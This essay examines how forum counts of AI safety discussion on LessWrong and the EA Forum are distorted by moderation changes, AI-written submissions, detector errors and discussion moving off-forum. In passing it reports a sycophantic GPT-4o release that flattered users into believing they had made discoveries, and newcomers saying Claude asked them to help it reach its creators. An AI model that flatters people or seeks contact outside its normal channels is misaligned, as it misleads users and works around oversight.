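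Post counts can miss news from 2026 because they exclude quick takes. For example, a quick take with 145 karma in *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024) relayed a mathematician's account of hearing from OpenAI researchers that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Big AI news also doesn't guarantee a livelier forum. *No comment* (DirectedEvolution, 2026), posted on 20 November 2026 after months of remarkable results in mathematics, described LessWrong as declining and saturated with material about AI. The explanations under discussion were an "eternal September", a lasting influx of newcomers who don't share a community's habits, and competition from Substack and from conversations with AI. DirectedEvolution suspected that they all played a part, but thought the greatest loss was of engaged readers, because leading authors seemed to comment on each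 other's posts less than they once had. If that's right, AI news could keep the number of posts high while people discuss them less.

### Newcomers who stay

Sometimes the people who arrive in a burst become the field's next researchers. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher quoted in Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal, thought the *Death With Dignity* essay could well have been the main reason more than half of the field's newcomers over the following year joined. Most of the newcomers he spoke to said either that they hadn't realised how bad the situation was or that they had assumed MIRI was dealing with it.

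This is an impression from occasional conversations, and people who seek out an alignment researcher on LessWrong are more likely than others to have been moved by a LessWrong essay. But it is plausible that alarm leads some people to work on AI safety. Someone could write a frightened post in April, join a training programme that summer and publish research the next year. An analyst who excluded the April burst as mere reaction would miss the first sign of that person entering the field.

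Most newcomers who posted about AI probably didn't follow that route. In 2023, a LessWrong moderator began drafting a list of recurring mistakes in new users' posts on the subject. One was proposing to build an AI that does nothing, which the moderator compared to "a very expensive rock". The moderator also thought original research required an uncommon combination of intelligence and dedication.

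A burst can also drive people away. One reader said in 2022 that LessWrong had so much AI writing that they read almost none of it and visited less often. Few posts cited earlier work, so it was hard to tell new ideas from old ones. Another reader, with no technical background, found the posts so distressing that they had hidden the AI tag and were close to blocking the site. If a burst brings in 50 authors who stay and 20 established ones leave, the number of authors rises by 30, but the field may have lost some of its most experienced critics.

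## Changes in software, moderation and AI-written submissions

Some jumps in forum activity occur because the people who run the sites changed the software or the rules, even though interest in AI safety may not have changed. A series break is a jump or bend in a count caused by a change in how people produce activity, how moderators admit it or how the site records it.

Suppose a site receives 600 posts a month and publishes all of them. Moderators then start rejecting the weakest 100, so the number published falls by 17%, to 500. A year later, the site receives 720 posts a month and moderators reject 220. The number published is still 500, although submissions have risen by a fifth.

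### The main breaks

Where the table says "by", the change may have come earlier.

| Date | Change | Count affected | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | LessWrong opens its rebuilt site, with a new karma system | Karma | Up |
| By March 2018 | Short notes on container pages (quick takes) on LessWrong | Posts and comments | Posts down, comments up |
| June 2020 | Tags on the EA Forum | Topic shares | Uncertain for earlier years |
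| April to May 2023 | LessWrong starts rejecting some first submissions | Published posts, new authors | Down |
| After April 2023 | Automatic rate limits on LessWrong | Posts and comments | Down |
| By mid-2023 | Separate Community section on the EA Forum | Reading and comments on the movement's own affairs | Down |
| By 27 March 2025 | LessWrong's first policy on AI writing | Rejected and published posts | Rejected up, published down |
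| Mid-2025 | EA Forum adopts LessWrong's rate limits and moves weak posts by new users off its front page | Comments, front-page posts | Down |
| 2025 | LessWrong's new front-page feed | Comments on old posts | Up |
| March 2026 | LessWrong extends automatic rejection to established users | Published posts | Down |
| 7 May 2026 | EA Forum asks authors to disclose AI writing | Posts declared as AI-written | Starts from zero |
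| 29 June 2026 | First pages of the EA Forum's new codebase | Cross-posts, tags | Down while faults last |
| 3 July 2026 | Automatic AI labels on the EA Forum | Posts labelled as AI-written | Up |

Tags create a less obvious break than the others, because people can label old posts at any time. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) charts AI's rise using LessWrong's core tags, so its chart depends on how thoroughly people had tagged posts from both 2021 and 2022. Tagging alone can't easily explain a sudden jump in one tag while the others hold steady, as happened in April 2022, though it could much more easily explain a slow drift over several years.

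### Karma inflation and the 2017 rebuild

Karma is the clearest case of inflation on these sites. If 20 people upvote a post and every vote is worth one point, the post gets 20 karma. If ten of those votes are worth one point, six are worth two and four are worth three, the same 20 people give it 34 karma, which is 70% more.

In 2018, the LessWrong team compared its own charts with an outsider's and attributed the rise in its karma chart mostly to the new system. Another user had charted the ratio of karma to comments, which also shifted at the relaunch. A team member attributed that shift to heavier votes and a change in how authors' votes for their own posts counted. Importing old data also caused a spike in the chart of voters.

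The team member suggested using the number of votes on each post, which the site also records. This removes the weights but counts upvotes and downvotes alike. A better correction, though more work, would be to look up every anonymised vote and count only the upvotes. Without one of these corrections, a chart of total karma across 2017 is a very weak measure of readers' approval.

One user and the team member disagreed about whether the rebuild affected the other numbers. The user found it curious that the relaunch had barely changed the numbers of posts and comments in the outsider's charts. The team member replied that the effect showed fairly clearly in several of the team's own charts, which included the numbers of people posting and commenting, and that scatter plots were too hard to judge by eye. But they agreed that the effect on the number of comments was minor.

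The two were partly looking at different counts. Ruben Bloom's analysis a year later found more newcomers voting than ever but fewer new commenters, so the new software could have had a visible effect on participation and only a small one on comments. The site's first full-time staff also contributed to any rise after September 2017, and the charts can't separate the effect of their work from that of the software.

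Another reader objected that the trend line on the karma chart ran straight through the relaunch, and suggested separate lines for the years before and after. This is good advice for any series break. If a site had 300 posts a month for two years and then 400 a month for two years, a single trend line would show steady growth, though there was none within either period.

### Screening new users

In early 2023, LessWrong published most of what newcomers wrote and let readers vote on it. By 9 April 2023, the team had announced tighter standards in *LW team is adjusting moderation policy*. In the discussion, one team member proposed limiting new users by default to one comment a day and one post a week, with higher limits for those whose work readers upvoted. Until the team could build something better, it planned to downvote weak material heavily, but downvoted posts are still included in post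 counts.

Within about a month, moderators were rejecting some first submissions outright, and by 4 May they had published a list of them. From then on, weak first posts that would earlier have appeared with negative scores were missing from most counts. This affects counts of new authors more than counts of posts, because the review applies to first-time authors.

The screening also affected some topics more than others. One of LessWrong's standard reasons for rejection was "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", and moderators held newcomers' writing on AI to a high standard because they were receiving so much of it. For example, if newcomers submitted 100 posts on AI and 50 on other subjects, and moderators accepted 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, AI would make up two thirds of the submissions but only half of the published posts (30 of 60). AI's share of LessWrong posts after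 spring 2023 therefore probably understates how much newcomers wanted to write about it.

Other reasons for rejection included muddled reasoning, ignoring earlier discussion and reposting blog posts that didn't suit the site. These are matters of judgement, and the moderators acknowledged that they often disagreed. One moderator thought new users should post something else before submitting fiction, because their fiction was too hard to assess, while another was more open to it. A change of moderator could therefore shift the count slightly even if the rules stayed the same.

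An analyst can partly correct for this break by adding the rejected posts, which are public, to the published ones. The total is more comparable with the pre-2023 series, when most of the rejected posts would have been published. However, the new system may also have changed what people submit. LessWrong told newcomers that they should now be less afraid to post, because the worst they faced was some feedback from the team rather than downvotes from many readers. The rejected posts also include many that don't belong in a measure of AI safety. In 2023, one reader found among them an article in Chinese and a video message to Eliezer Yudkowsky whose point was still unclear after three minutes.

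Rate limits apply to people who are already posting. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* describes limits on how often heavily downvoted users can post and comment. The limits depend on a user's total karma, the karma of their last 20 posts or comments, and how readers received their work in the past month. In mid-2025, the EA Forum replaced its few existing limits with LessWrong's. Cheng gave the growing amount of poor AI-generated writing by new users as a particular reason.

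One EA Forum user worried that a small group with strong votes could silence someone whose views they disliked, and that one or two bad comments could outweigh many decent ones. The user proposed rate-limiting people only if about two thirds of the votes on their work were negative. Rate limits pose a more practical problem for anyone counting comments, because they take effect during heated arguments. People downvote each other more, the software restricts more of them, and the burst of comments peaks lower than it would have in 2022.

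### Where a post appears, and whether its tags work

Some changes affect how many people see posts without changing the number of posts. The EA Forum gave Community posts their own section, which should have reduced reading and comments on them, particularly by people who come for other subjects. CEA was reporting hours for the category separately in the first half of 2023, as the arguments over FTX were dying down, so it would be hard to say how much of that spring's fall in comments came from the new layout.

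In mid-2025 Cheng announced that moderators could move weak posts by new users from the front page to "Personal blog", a less visible category. The posts stay public, so this would lower a count of front-page posts but not a count of all posts. At the time Cheng said moderators had moved very few posts. They have since done so more often, and AI-written posts are the most likely to be moved.

LessWrong's new feed mixes recent writing with posts from the archive, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, thought it showed too many old ones. People who come across a 2019 post in the feed may comment on it, so an analyst who dates comments by their post's publication date would count some 2025 comments as 2019 activity.

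The EA Forum's move to a new codebase began on 29 June 2026 with the home page and the post page, which account for a little over 80% of the site's traffic. Users then reported several faults that could affect counts. Some couldn't remove tags from posts, and one tried to add three tags, saw a message confirming each, and found that none had been saved. On 3 August another user couldn't log in to cross-post an article to LessWrong. Cross-posting had also been faulty in the autumn of 2025, while LessWrong was changing its own software. A drop in the number of texts shared between the two sites in these months might only reflect problems with cross-posting.

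Etherington also asked people who download the forum in bulk to use a separate address, because automated visitors had been causing problems on the main site. That should remove some automated traffic there. But programs written before the change may now fail or miss records, so anyone extending an old series past June 2026 should first check that their program still returns the old totals for earlier months.

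### The flood of 2025

Language models caused a much larger break than any of these, more than tripling LessWrong's submissions in 2025. Lightcone's new moderation tools cut processing time by about 40%. If that means time per submission, three times the volume would still take about 80% more moderation time in total (3 × 0.6 = 1.8).

Lightcone attributed a March 2025 jump in its chart of rejected posts to the release of a very sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. A model that flatters its users could well persuade more of them that they had made a discovery worth publishing. But OpenAI's most notorious sycophantic update came out in late April, so an earlier version would have to be responsible for the jump. LessWrong also adopted its first policy on AI writing in March, and stricter rules raise the number of rejections even if submissions stay the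 same. According to the policy, suspected AI writing was already increasing. GPT-4o probably contributed to the jump, but the chart can't show how much.

In mid-2025 a LessWrong moderator said the site was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who believed they had awakened some emergent being in a chatbot, and whose posts mostly looked AI-generated. A colleague's table showed a lower average of about eight a day over the previous month, up from less than one. The table left out comments, but there were only about 80 of those in the month, fewer than three a day. The lower figure puzzled the moderator, because the team seemed to face about 30 new users each morning and to reject most of them for AI writing. People who read such posts every morning may overestimate how many there are. The moderator also suspected that the team sometimes put off reviewing posts and then faced several days' worth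 at once.

Even eight submissions a day comes to about 240 a month, about half the 477 posts LessWrong published in the month before Inkhaven. Many of the authors probably came because a chatbot recommended the site. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this kind of writing, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

The kinds of submissions change as new models are released. About eight months after describing the awakened chatbots, the same moderator was seeing fewer submissions of that kind and more reports of machine-learning experiments that looked plausible at a glance. The team disagreed about whether a couple of these were genuine research. Later, newcomers said that Claude, Anthropic's model, had asked them to help it reach its creators. The moderator thought the Opus 4.7 release was responsible. A chart of submissions about AI consciousness would therefore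 follow model releases more closely than the number of people researching the subject.

### LessWrong's two policies

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, let established users write with the help of a large language model (LLM) if they added significant value and vouched for the result. They were to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant and, as a rough guide, spend at least one minute on every 50 words. Raw AI text could go in a labelled section that readers had to click to open. First-time writers couldn't use AI text at all. The policy also addressed AI agents directly, and allowed one to post without a human partner if it had little-known information that would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

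In practice, the ban on AI style was nearly a ban on AI writing. Moderators later admitted that they had enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. Posts that established users published in 2025 therefore contain an unknown amount of AI-written text.

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from March 2026, defines "LLM output" as text that an AI wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote but an AI substantially revised. All of it must go in a block labeled with the model's name. The policy exempts light AI editing, code, and facts or arguments that an author found with AI help but put into their own words. A later note adds that people who aren't fluent in English can write in their own language and have an AI translate word for word.

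LessWrong was already automatically rejecting new users' posts that scored too high on its AI detector. In March 2026 it extended this rule to established users and lowered the threshold for everyone. Text inside the labelled blocks is exempt from the scan. Counts of published posts from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable, especially for regular authors, since newcomers' posts were already being scanned.

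The written rule and the detector don't always give the same result. Neel Nanda often dictates a draft, has an AI turn it into prose in Nanda's style and then edits the result. Nanda read the policy as requiring an AI label on four popular posts. A moderator ran them through the site's detector, and each scored 0.0. Habryka said that the posts were fine and that tidying up dictation was different from AI writing. Habryka put the line between light and heavy editing somewhere between changing scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

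LessWrong marks each labelled block of AI text in the page's code, so a program could remove those blocks and count only the remaining words. Readers have more trouble distinguishing the blocks, which differ from ordinary text mainly in typeface. Several users complained that they couldn't see where a block ended.

### From disclosure to automatic labels on the EA Forum

*EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) did not ban AI writing, but required authors from 7 May to disclose at the top of a post if AI had written a good deal of it. Tremlett and Francis wanted to leave readers free to decide, while making AI drafting slightly less attractive to authors.

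The disclosure rule lasted eight weeks. Some authors who had only used AI for research, or hadn't used it at all, added unnecessary notes. Others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially. Moderators had been checking doubtful cases with Pangram, the detector that Ruby tested on LessWrong posts, and found it remarkably accurate. On 3 July they dropped the disclosure rule and began to label posts according to their Pangram scores. A post is now either unlabelled or labelled as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written.

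A chart of AI-written posts on the EA Forum in 2026 would have no labels to count before 7 May, then rely on authors' own statements until 3 July and on a detector after that. It would rise at both dates even if authors' habits never changed. The labels also miss some AI writing because Tremlett and Francis deliberately set the boundaries to leave posts with a small amount of it unlabelled. Comments and quick takes get no labels.

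Authors can see the label before they publish by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This is fair to people whose own writing the detector has misjudged, but it also lets others reword an AI draft until the label disappears.

### Whether to allow AI writing

LessWrong's moderators object to unmarked AI text mainly because readers want to know what the author thinks. A reader who asks why an author is so sure of a claim gains nothing from hearing that the author didn't write the sentence and, on reflection, isn't sure. One moderator cared more about the author's promise that every sentence in a post is worth the reader's time. The same moderator thought that relying heavily on AI to write would be a mistake for more than three quarters of the site's users.

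In *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, NickLaing (2026) polled EA Forum users on how much of a post's wording they were comfortable with AI writing, leaving aside its use for research and brainstorming. Many respondents were more relaxed about this than the moderator Toby Tremlett had expected, though another moderator pointed out that some had imagined an AI that wrote as well as a person. NickLaing wants to deal with people directly and thinks AI prose all sounds alike.

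Users who defend AI-assisted writing make practical arguments. One EA Forum user, who works more than 60 hours a week and writes slowly, often has to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. Another compared AI drafting to ghostwriting, since senior researchers sometimes talk an idea through and leave a junior colleague to write it down. Some users would rely on karma to filter posts, because a bad post soon drops out of view whoever wrote it. Opponents reply that this filtering takes readers' time. A post's length no longer shows that somebody thought it worth hours of work, because a long AI post may have taken its author a minute.

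*LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, on the essayist Gwern's website, sets out a middle course for LessWrong, in which people may post AI text as a sample of what a model writes but must otherwise improve it before posting. But authors seem to be poor judges of whether they have improved it. One LessWrong user had dictated two thirds of a long series, with Claude cleaning up the transcripts, and protested that the new rule would ruin the project. The user later reread the drafts, found them basically useless and replaced almost every sentence by hand. Another user argued that AI would soon write better comments than people do, posted an AI version of the argument as proof, and changed their mind after reading it properly.

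Two anecdotes don't settle the argument, and Nanda's posts are a good counterexample. But the anecdotes suggest that authors' own statements are weak evidence of how much AI writing a forum contains, as the EA Forum also found.

In early 2026 a LessWrong user argued that the site's rules on AI-written submissions would drive away people who use AI agents to do alignment research. These people would have to produce good work and also persuade readers to take it seriously despite a label that most associate with rubbish. A moderator replied that the models of the time couldn't yet do useful alignment research, and that when they could, the results would probably come from the AI companies first. If the user was right, a growing share of the field's output will appear elsewhere, and LessWrong's post count will understate that output.

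### Submissions, published posts and human writing

Before 2023, it made little difference whether an analyst counted posts submitted to LessWrong, posts published there or posts written by humans. These are now three separate series. Submissions more than tripled in 2025, but published posts rose much less in the months with available figures. One user counted 477 in a month before Inkhaven and 507 in February 2026, which is about 18% more posts per day because February is shorter. Nobody has published a series for human-written posts.

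The number of published posts can't be used as a count of human-written posts, because both sites publish some AI text. LessWrong allows it in labelled blocks, and some unlabelled AI text gets past its detector. The EA Forum labels AI posts and mostly leaves them up. A comparison of the two sites' totals in 2026 would therefore compare a LessWrong total that excludes most detected AI writing with an EA Forum total that includes it.

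Counting the posts that an AI detector doesn't flag gives only an estimate of the number of human-written posts, because the detector flags some human posts and misses some AI posts. Suppose people write 500 posts in each of two months, AI posts rise from 100 in the first month to 1,000 in the second, and the detector flags 2% of human posts in both.

| | First month | Second month, 5% of AI posts missed | Second month, 20% of AI posts missed |
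|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts that pass | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| AI posts that pass | 5 | 50 | 200 |
| Estimated human posts | 495 | 540 | 690 |
| Apparent growth | | 9% | 39% |

Although people wrote exactly as much as before, human writing seems to grow by 9% with an unchanged detector, because the detector mistakes some of the additional AI posts for human ones. If new models are also harder to detect, the apparent growth is 39%. In spring 2025, Habryka thought that a month or two of new models had already made AI submissions much harder for moderators to recognise.

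False positives have the opposite effect, making human writing seem to decline. The detector will flag more human posts if people pick up chatbots' writing habits or if a site lowers its threshold, as LessWrong did in March 2026. In *A letter to the editor*, a new LessWrong member who had read the rejected posts to learn the rules was surprised by how many moderators had turned down as suspected AI writing. This member complained that detectors wrongly flag human prose like their own.

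An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the estimate. If *f* is the share of human posts that the detector flags and *m* is the share of AI posts that it misses, the number of human posts is (posts not flagged − *m* × all posts) ÷ (1 − *f* − *m*). For the last column of the table, this gives (690 − 0.2 × 1,500) ÷ 0.78 = 500, which is correct. An analyst who believed that the detector missed only 10% of AI posts would get 614.

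The detector's false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the share of AI-written posts it misses. If it flags a post from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it is almost certainly wrong, though the rate may differ for newer posts because people may write differently now. The share it misses changes with every new model and with how much authors edit. One EA Forum user reported that a post was labeled more than 90% human-written when a human had written only its first sentence.

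A critic of LessWrong's policy cited a study in which another detector, GPTZero, gave long human essays an average 14.75% probability of being AI-written. This average is not an error rate, though it is often taken for one. A detector with a 50% threshold could give every human essay a score of about 15% and flag none of them.

### How much of it is AI-written

Ruby's test of 2026 submissions is the closest thing to a measurement of the AI-written share on LessWrong. Pangram flagged 74% of new users' submissions and 6% of established users'. The figure for new users is robust to detection errors. If Pangram misses 10% of AI posts, the true share is about 82% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 81% with a rate of 5%. Under the same assumptions, the share for established users is 5.6% or 1.2%. These error rates are hypothetical, but any small share is sensitive to false alarms. New users' submissions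 are clearly mostly AI-written, while established users may submit hardly any AI text that Pangram can detect.

The only evidence of AI-written posts on the EA Forum is one reader's impression. In 2026, this daily reader complained that many of the 15 to 20 posts on a typical day were long ones by brand-new users, and that these usually turned out to be entirely AI-generated. The reader wanted the site to delete them so that real newcomers would have a chance.

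Data from other sites give some idea of how common AI-written posts are. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports an analysis by Pangram's makers that flagged a quarter of social media posts over 250 words as AI-written. The share was 41% on LinkedIn and about 10% on Substack, where many LessWrong authors also publish. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, the data came from about a million posts seen by people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share its results. What those people saw may differ from what was posted on each site as a whole. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* is better suited to tracking change because it scanned almost half a million web pages from the past five years. The earliest pages date from well before ChatGPT, so they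 show how often the detector wrongly flags human writing.

AI writing seems to have affected replies much less than posts. The Decoder reports that 98% of replies on Reddit were human-written, while standalone posts contained AI text far more often. LessWrong's rejections in mid-2025 fit this pattern. The site rejected about 80 comments in a month for AI writing, which was at most 2% of the number it published if users were still posting 1,000 to 2,000 comments a week, as in late 2024. It rejected about half as many posts for AI writing as it published. For 2025 and 2026, comments by established users are probably a safer basis for measuring growth than posts, although neither site has published a check of how many of those comments AI wrote.

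## Discussion that moved to Slack, Discord, newsletters and private documents

Even an accurate count of posts and comments covers only what people write on the forums. People who work on AI safety also talk in chat groups, on social media, in newsletters, in shared documents and in offices, and nobody knows how much of the discussion happens in each place. When discussion moves between them and the forums, a forum's counts can rise or fall even if the total amount of discussion stays the same.

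### How a falling share hides growth

Suppose people interested in AI safety write 1,000 messages a month, 60% of them on the forums. A few years later they write 2,000 a month, but only 30% on the forums. The forums receive 600 messages a month in both periods, so a chart of forum activity is flat even though discussion has doubled. The table compares this case with two others, and all the figures are invented.

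| Invented case | All messages | Forums' share | Messages on the forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion grows but moves to private chat | 1,000 → 2,000 | 60% → 30% | 600 → 600 |
| Discussion grows and the share stays the same | 1,000 → 2,000 | 60% → 60% | 600 → 1,200 |
| Bloggers move to the forums and write no more than before | 1,000 → 1,000 | 30% → 60% | 300 → 600 |

An analyst who knew the two shares could correct for this by multiplying the forum count's growth factor by the old share and dividing by the new one. In the first case, this gives 1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, meaning that total discussion doubled. But small errors in the shares change the estimate a lot. If the analyst put the new share at 40%, the same flat count would imply growth of 50%, and at 20% it would imply 200%.

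Measuring each medium's share of the discussion would also require a common unit, because a chat message may be three words long and a forum post 5,000. Counting words would help, but it would give banter the same weight as argument. It would be better to ask a random sample of researchers to record for a week where they discussed their work, and to repeat this every year. Nobody appears to have published such a survey.

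### Slack and Discord

EleutherAI's chat is unusually easy for outsiders to study. The research group formed in July 2020 to build a public equivalent of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that the whole organisation is a server on the chat service Discord. Anyone can join, nearly every channel is open, and members seldom use voice or video calls, so most of their work leaves a searchable written record. One section of the server is for technical alignment, with commentary on new papers and reading groups for beginners.

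Much of this talk would probably never have become forum posts. Phang and colleagues think the server's lighthearted tone makes researchers more willing to share half-supported guesses, practical details and negative results. Some of it surfaced later in a series of EleutherAI blog posts on alignment, which came largely out of discussions on the server. Readers of those posts see the conclusions but little of the conversation that led to them.

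The paper doesn't count members or messages. Membership would be hard to define, because people belong to EleutherAI if they consider themselves members, and many who talk on the server never join a project.

Discord's public listings show how many members a server has and how many are online, but neither figure counts messages, and both reveal little about activity. For example, the listing for Ai2, a nonprofit AI lab whose server isn't about AI safety, showed 3,682 members, 309 of them online, and compared the level of chat to "a chill coffee shop". The member count includes people who joined once and never came back, so it can keep rising after people stop posting. The number online depends on the time of day.

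Other groups keep more of their discussion private. Phang and colleagues contrast EleutherAI with BigScience, an open-model project that used an invite-only Slack, and with LAION, which did a substantial amount of its research on a second, private Discord server. (Slack is a chat service for workplaces.)

The largest chat group in AI safety seems to be the AI Alignment Slack. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, a guide to the field's groups and events, gives the Slack's size only as "thousands". A related directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, rates groups by level of activity. It rates the AI Alignment Slack, LessWrong and the YouTuber Rob Miles's Discord server all as "very active", a rating that a group could keep even if it doubled in size.

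Smaller groups can be hard to find. *AI alignment fieldbuilding* mentions an invite-only Slack for people who work on the field's infrastructure, where applicants have to describe their involvement to an organiser. In *How can I join EA Slack spaces focused on AI governance*, a newcomer asks whether a Slack for AI policy exists and how to request access. When LessWrong users tried to list the field's chat groups, one contributor stayed vague because they didn't know how public some of them were meant to be. A volunteer directory eventually listed 49 online communities, but a directory grows when people report old groups as well as when they start new ones.

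Some of the discussion in chat groups is about forum posts. *AI safety Discord community requesting help* describes a plan for a new Discord server that would automatically re-post everything from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for members to discuss. Replies on that server would not appear in LessWrong's comment count, so fewer comments per post could mean that people have lost interest or that they are discussing the same posts elsewhere. Automatic re-posts would also inflate any count of the server's messages.

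The forums' tone pushes casual conversation elsewhere. One EA Forum user complained in early 2025 that the site's dry, academic style made them feel they had to write like a robot. Another also found the Forum intimidating but wanted it to stay serious, and suggested a prominent link to a Slack group for people who wanted something lighter. They had learned of the group only at a conference. If jokes, quick questions and encouragement move to Slack, the Forum's comment count falls without much loss of serious discussion.

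### Twitter and Substack

Posts on Twitter (now X) are mostly public but scattered across thousands of personal accounts, and an analyst has to decide which accounts belong to the field. Some research findings appear there first. EleutherAI's open discussions made it easy for others to publish its ideas without credit, so its researchers have cited their own tweets to correct the record.

Substack, which hosts newsletters and blogs, competes more directly with the forums because people use it for long essays. When Cheng described the EA Forum's falling usage in early 2025, a user wondered whether the revival of blogging on Substack had drawn away some of the better writing. Cheng couldn't say whether Substack helped or harmed the Forum overall. Some authors copied their newsletters to the Forum, and CEA's staff did this for a few of them. Some got more response on the Forum than on Substack.

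A user who had started a Substack six months earlier suspected that Substack might help the Forum, since writers can find subscribers by copying their essays there. But this user hadn't copied any, because most of their essays weren't about effective altruism and the two that were seemed too introductory. They said they wouldn't have written those two for the Forum anyway, so it would be wrong to count them as writing lost to Substack.

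These are the impressions of a few people on the Forum, and people who had left it entirely for Substack were unlikely to join the discussion. A direct test would be to compare what regular Forum writers published on the Forum and in their newsletters, before and after they started the newsletters. If their Forum posts fell by about as much as their newsletter essays rose, and few essays appeared in both places, the writing had moved.

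### Private documents and offices

Private documents are a greater problem than newsletters because outsiders can't count them. In 2026 an EA Forum user asked whether the Forum's staff had encouraged important decision-makers to write there instead of discussing matters in internal Google Docs. Tremlett replied that they had, and that some great posts had come from nudging organisations and small conferences to publish. The main obstacle was staff time. The number of posts from such organisations therefore depends partly on how often a very small team can remind them to publish.

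Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, split discussion of one of its surveys between the EA Forum and a Google Doc. Eli Rose published the results as seven Forum posts and as a single document. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose invited comments in either place, preferring the Forum for substantive discussion and the document for quick questions about particular passages. That post received four comments on the Forum, but forum counts exclude any comments on the document. A fuller version of the results was not public, though people could ask to discuss it if that might help their work.

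Conversations in shared offices leave even less of a record. Lightcone Infrastructure began running physical spaces in 2021 because LessWrong users kept saying in interviews that they needed collaborators and detailed feedback more than new website features. It ran offices in Berkeley for a year or two, then bought a hotel there and turned it into a campus called Lighthaven. The campus has many small nooks that break large groups into conversations of two to six people. Its events calendar shows how many gatherings took place, but not what people discussed.

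Some of those conversations lead to posts. One donor to Lightcone described getting the beginning of an idea in a Lighthaven nook, developing it there with friends, discussing it on a podcast, writing it up as a first LessWrong post, and then giving talks based on it at three conferences. All of this added one post to LessWrong's count. Lightcone thinks new readers who become active contributors usually need three to four years and a lot of time with people in person. A rise in posts this year could therefore partly reflect conversations from several years ago.

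### Writing that moved to LessWrong

Writers have moved to the forums as well as away from them. *We are living in a suboptimal blogosphere* describes writers moving first from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong, and later from LessWrong to other places, including Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex and the EA Forum. Moving can also change what people write. Anyone could post on LessWrong, but people who followed Alexander to Slate Star Codex could only comment, because only he could post there.

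*LessWrong 2.0*, a plan for reviving the site, proposed gathering in one place the writing that many people in the community were posting on personal blogs, Twitter and Tumblr, so that it would be easier to follow. If the revival worked as intended, part of LessWrong's growth after 2017 came from writing that would otherwise have appeared on someone's blog, and the total amount of writing grew less than the site did.

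Lightcone Infrastructure argues instead that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong was written only for LessWrong, and that the vast majority would not have been published without the forum. Its example is *What Failure Looks Like*, an influential essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has his own blog on alignment but published this essay only on the Alignment Forum.

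This example fits both accounts. Christiano may have written the essay because he expected good readers on the forum, or he may have written it anyway and chosen the forum over the blog. An essay can appear in only one place without it being true that it would otherwise have gone unpublished.

Existing writing can also move onto the forums. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI described becoming more comfortable, because of LessWrong, with polishing and posting dialogues that had been private or on Arbital, an earlier website for explanations. Posting private writing makes more of the field's existing thinking public, while reposting writing from Arbital only brings it a larger audience.

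Part of the Alignment Forum's early growth probably came from private knowledge becoming public. Lightcone estimated that in 2017, understanding alignment from public writing was either impossible or took more than 200 hours, because so much depended on conversations with a few researchers. It estimated that by 2020, many people could get a workable introduction from 20 to 30 hours with LessWrong's best material. Lightcone made these estimates while asking for donations, but the Alignment Forum's founders had set out to make private knowledge public, and doing so would increase the number of posts.

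The surge in AI posts from 2022 onwards is less likely to have come from writers moving from their own blogs to LessWrong. Many of the posts seem to be by people new to the subject, who had no established AI blog to leave, though some might have started one if LessWrong hadn't existed.

### Open Philanthropy's surveys

Surveys are the main evidence about people who read or discuss what is on the forums but don't post. Open Philanthropy ran two, in 2020 and 2023, to learn what had drawn people into work on AI safety and other global risks and what had made them more effective.

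For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited 242 people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, and 217 took part. Many spent about three hours on it, for a $200 payment or donation. Among other things, the survey asked how much each of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places had helped or hindered the respondent's positive impact. Rose turned the answers into points, such as −1 for "slightly hindered" and 3 for "helped". If a respondent chose both for the same influence, it received the average, 1.

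Rose found that organisations accounted for 60 to 70% of the total impact, writing for 20 to 30%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms for 10 to 20%. LessWrong ranked in a second tier, behind influences such as 80,000 Hours and university groups. These categories understate the forums' contribution because the survey counted Yudkowsky's works separately, as writing, although many people read them on LessWrong.

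Another question asked people to name the biggest influences on their lives, without giving them a list to choose from. Among the answers that Rose could categorize, direct contact with particular people received about 30% of the credit, and groups and discussion platforms together received about 10%. This is the best evidence that many conversations that shape the field leave no public record. But some people must have met those contacts through a forum.

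In 2023, about 350 people took part, and each chose up to four influences from a list as the most important. Lightcone Infrastructure reports the results rounded to the nearest five.

| Influence | Times chosen, 2023 |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 40 |

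One person could choose both of the last two rows, so their counts can't be added. Between 45 and 85 people, or roughly 13 to 24% of respondents, chose at least one. Either figure would be high for a website, but it measures influence on careers over several years, not how much people used the site in 2023.

Almost everyone invited in 2020 replied, so the main bias comes from who was invited. As Rose warned, the survey mostly collected success stories. It largely missed people who began to move towards this work and then turned away, including any whom LessWrong had put off. In 2024 Rose wrote that respondents to both surveys were "selected for having been positively impacted". Both surveys included questions about harm, but Rose doubted that the answers captured it well.

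A forum could therefore drive away half of the people it attracts and still do well in these surveys. The 2020 results contain a hint of this. Although the respondents were people who had stayed, they reported negative feelings and effects more often for organisations, writing and platforms associated with the rationality community than for others.

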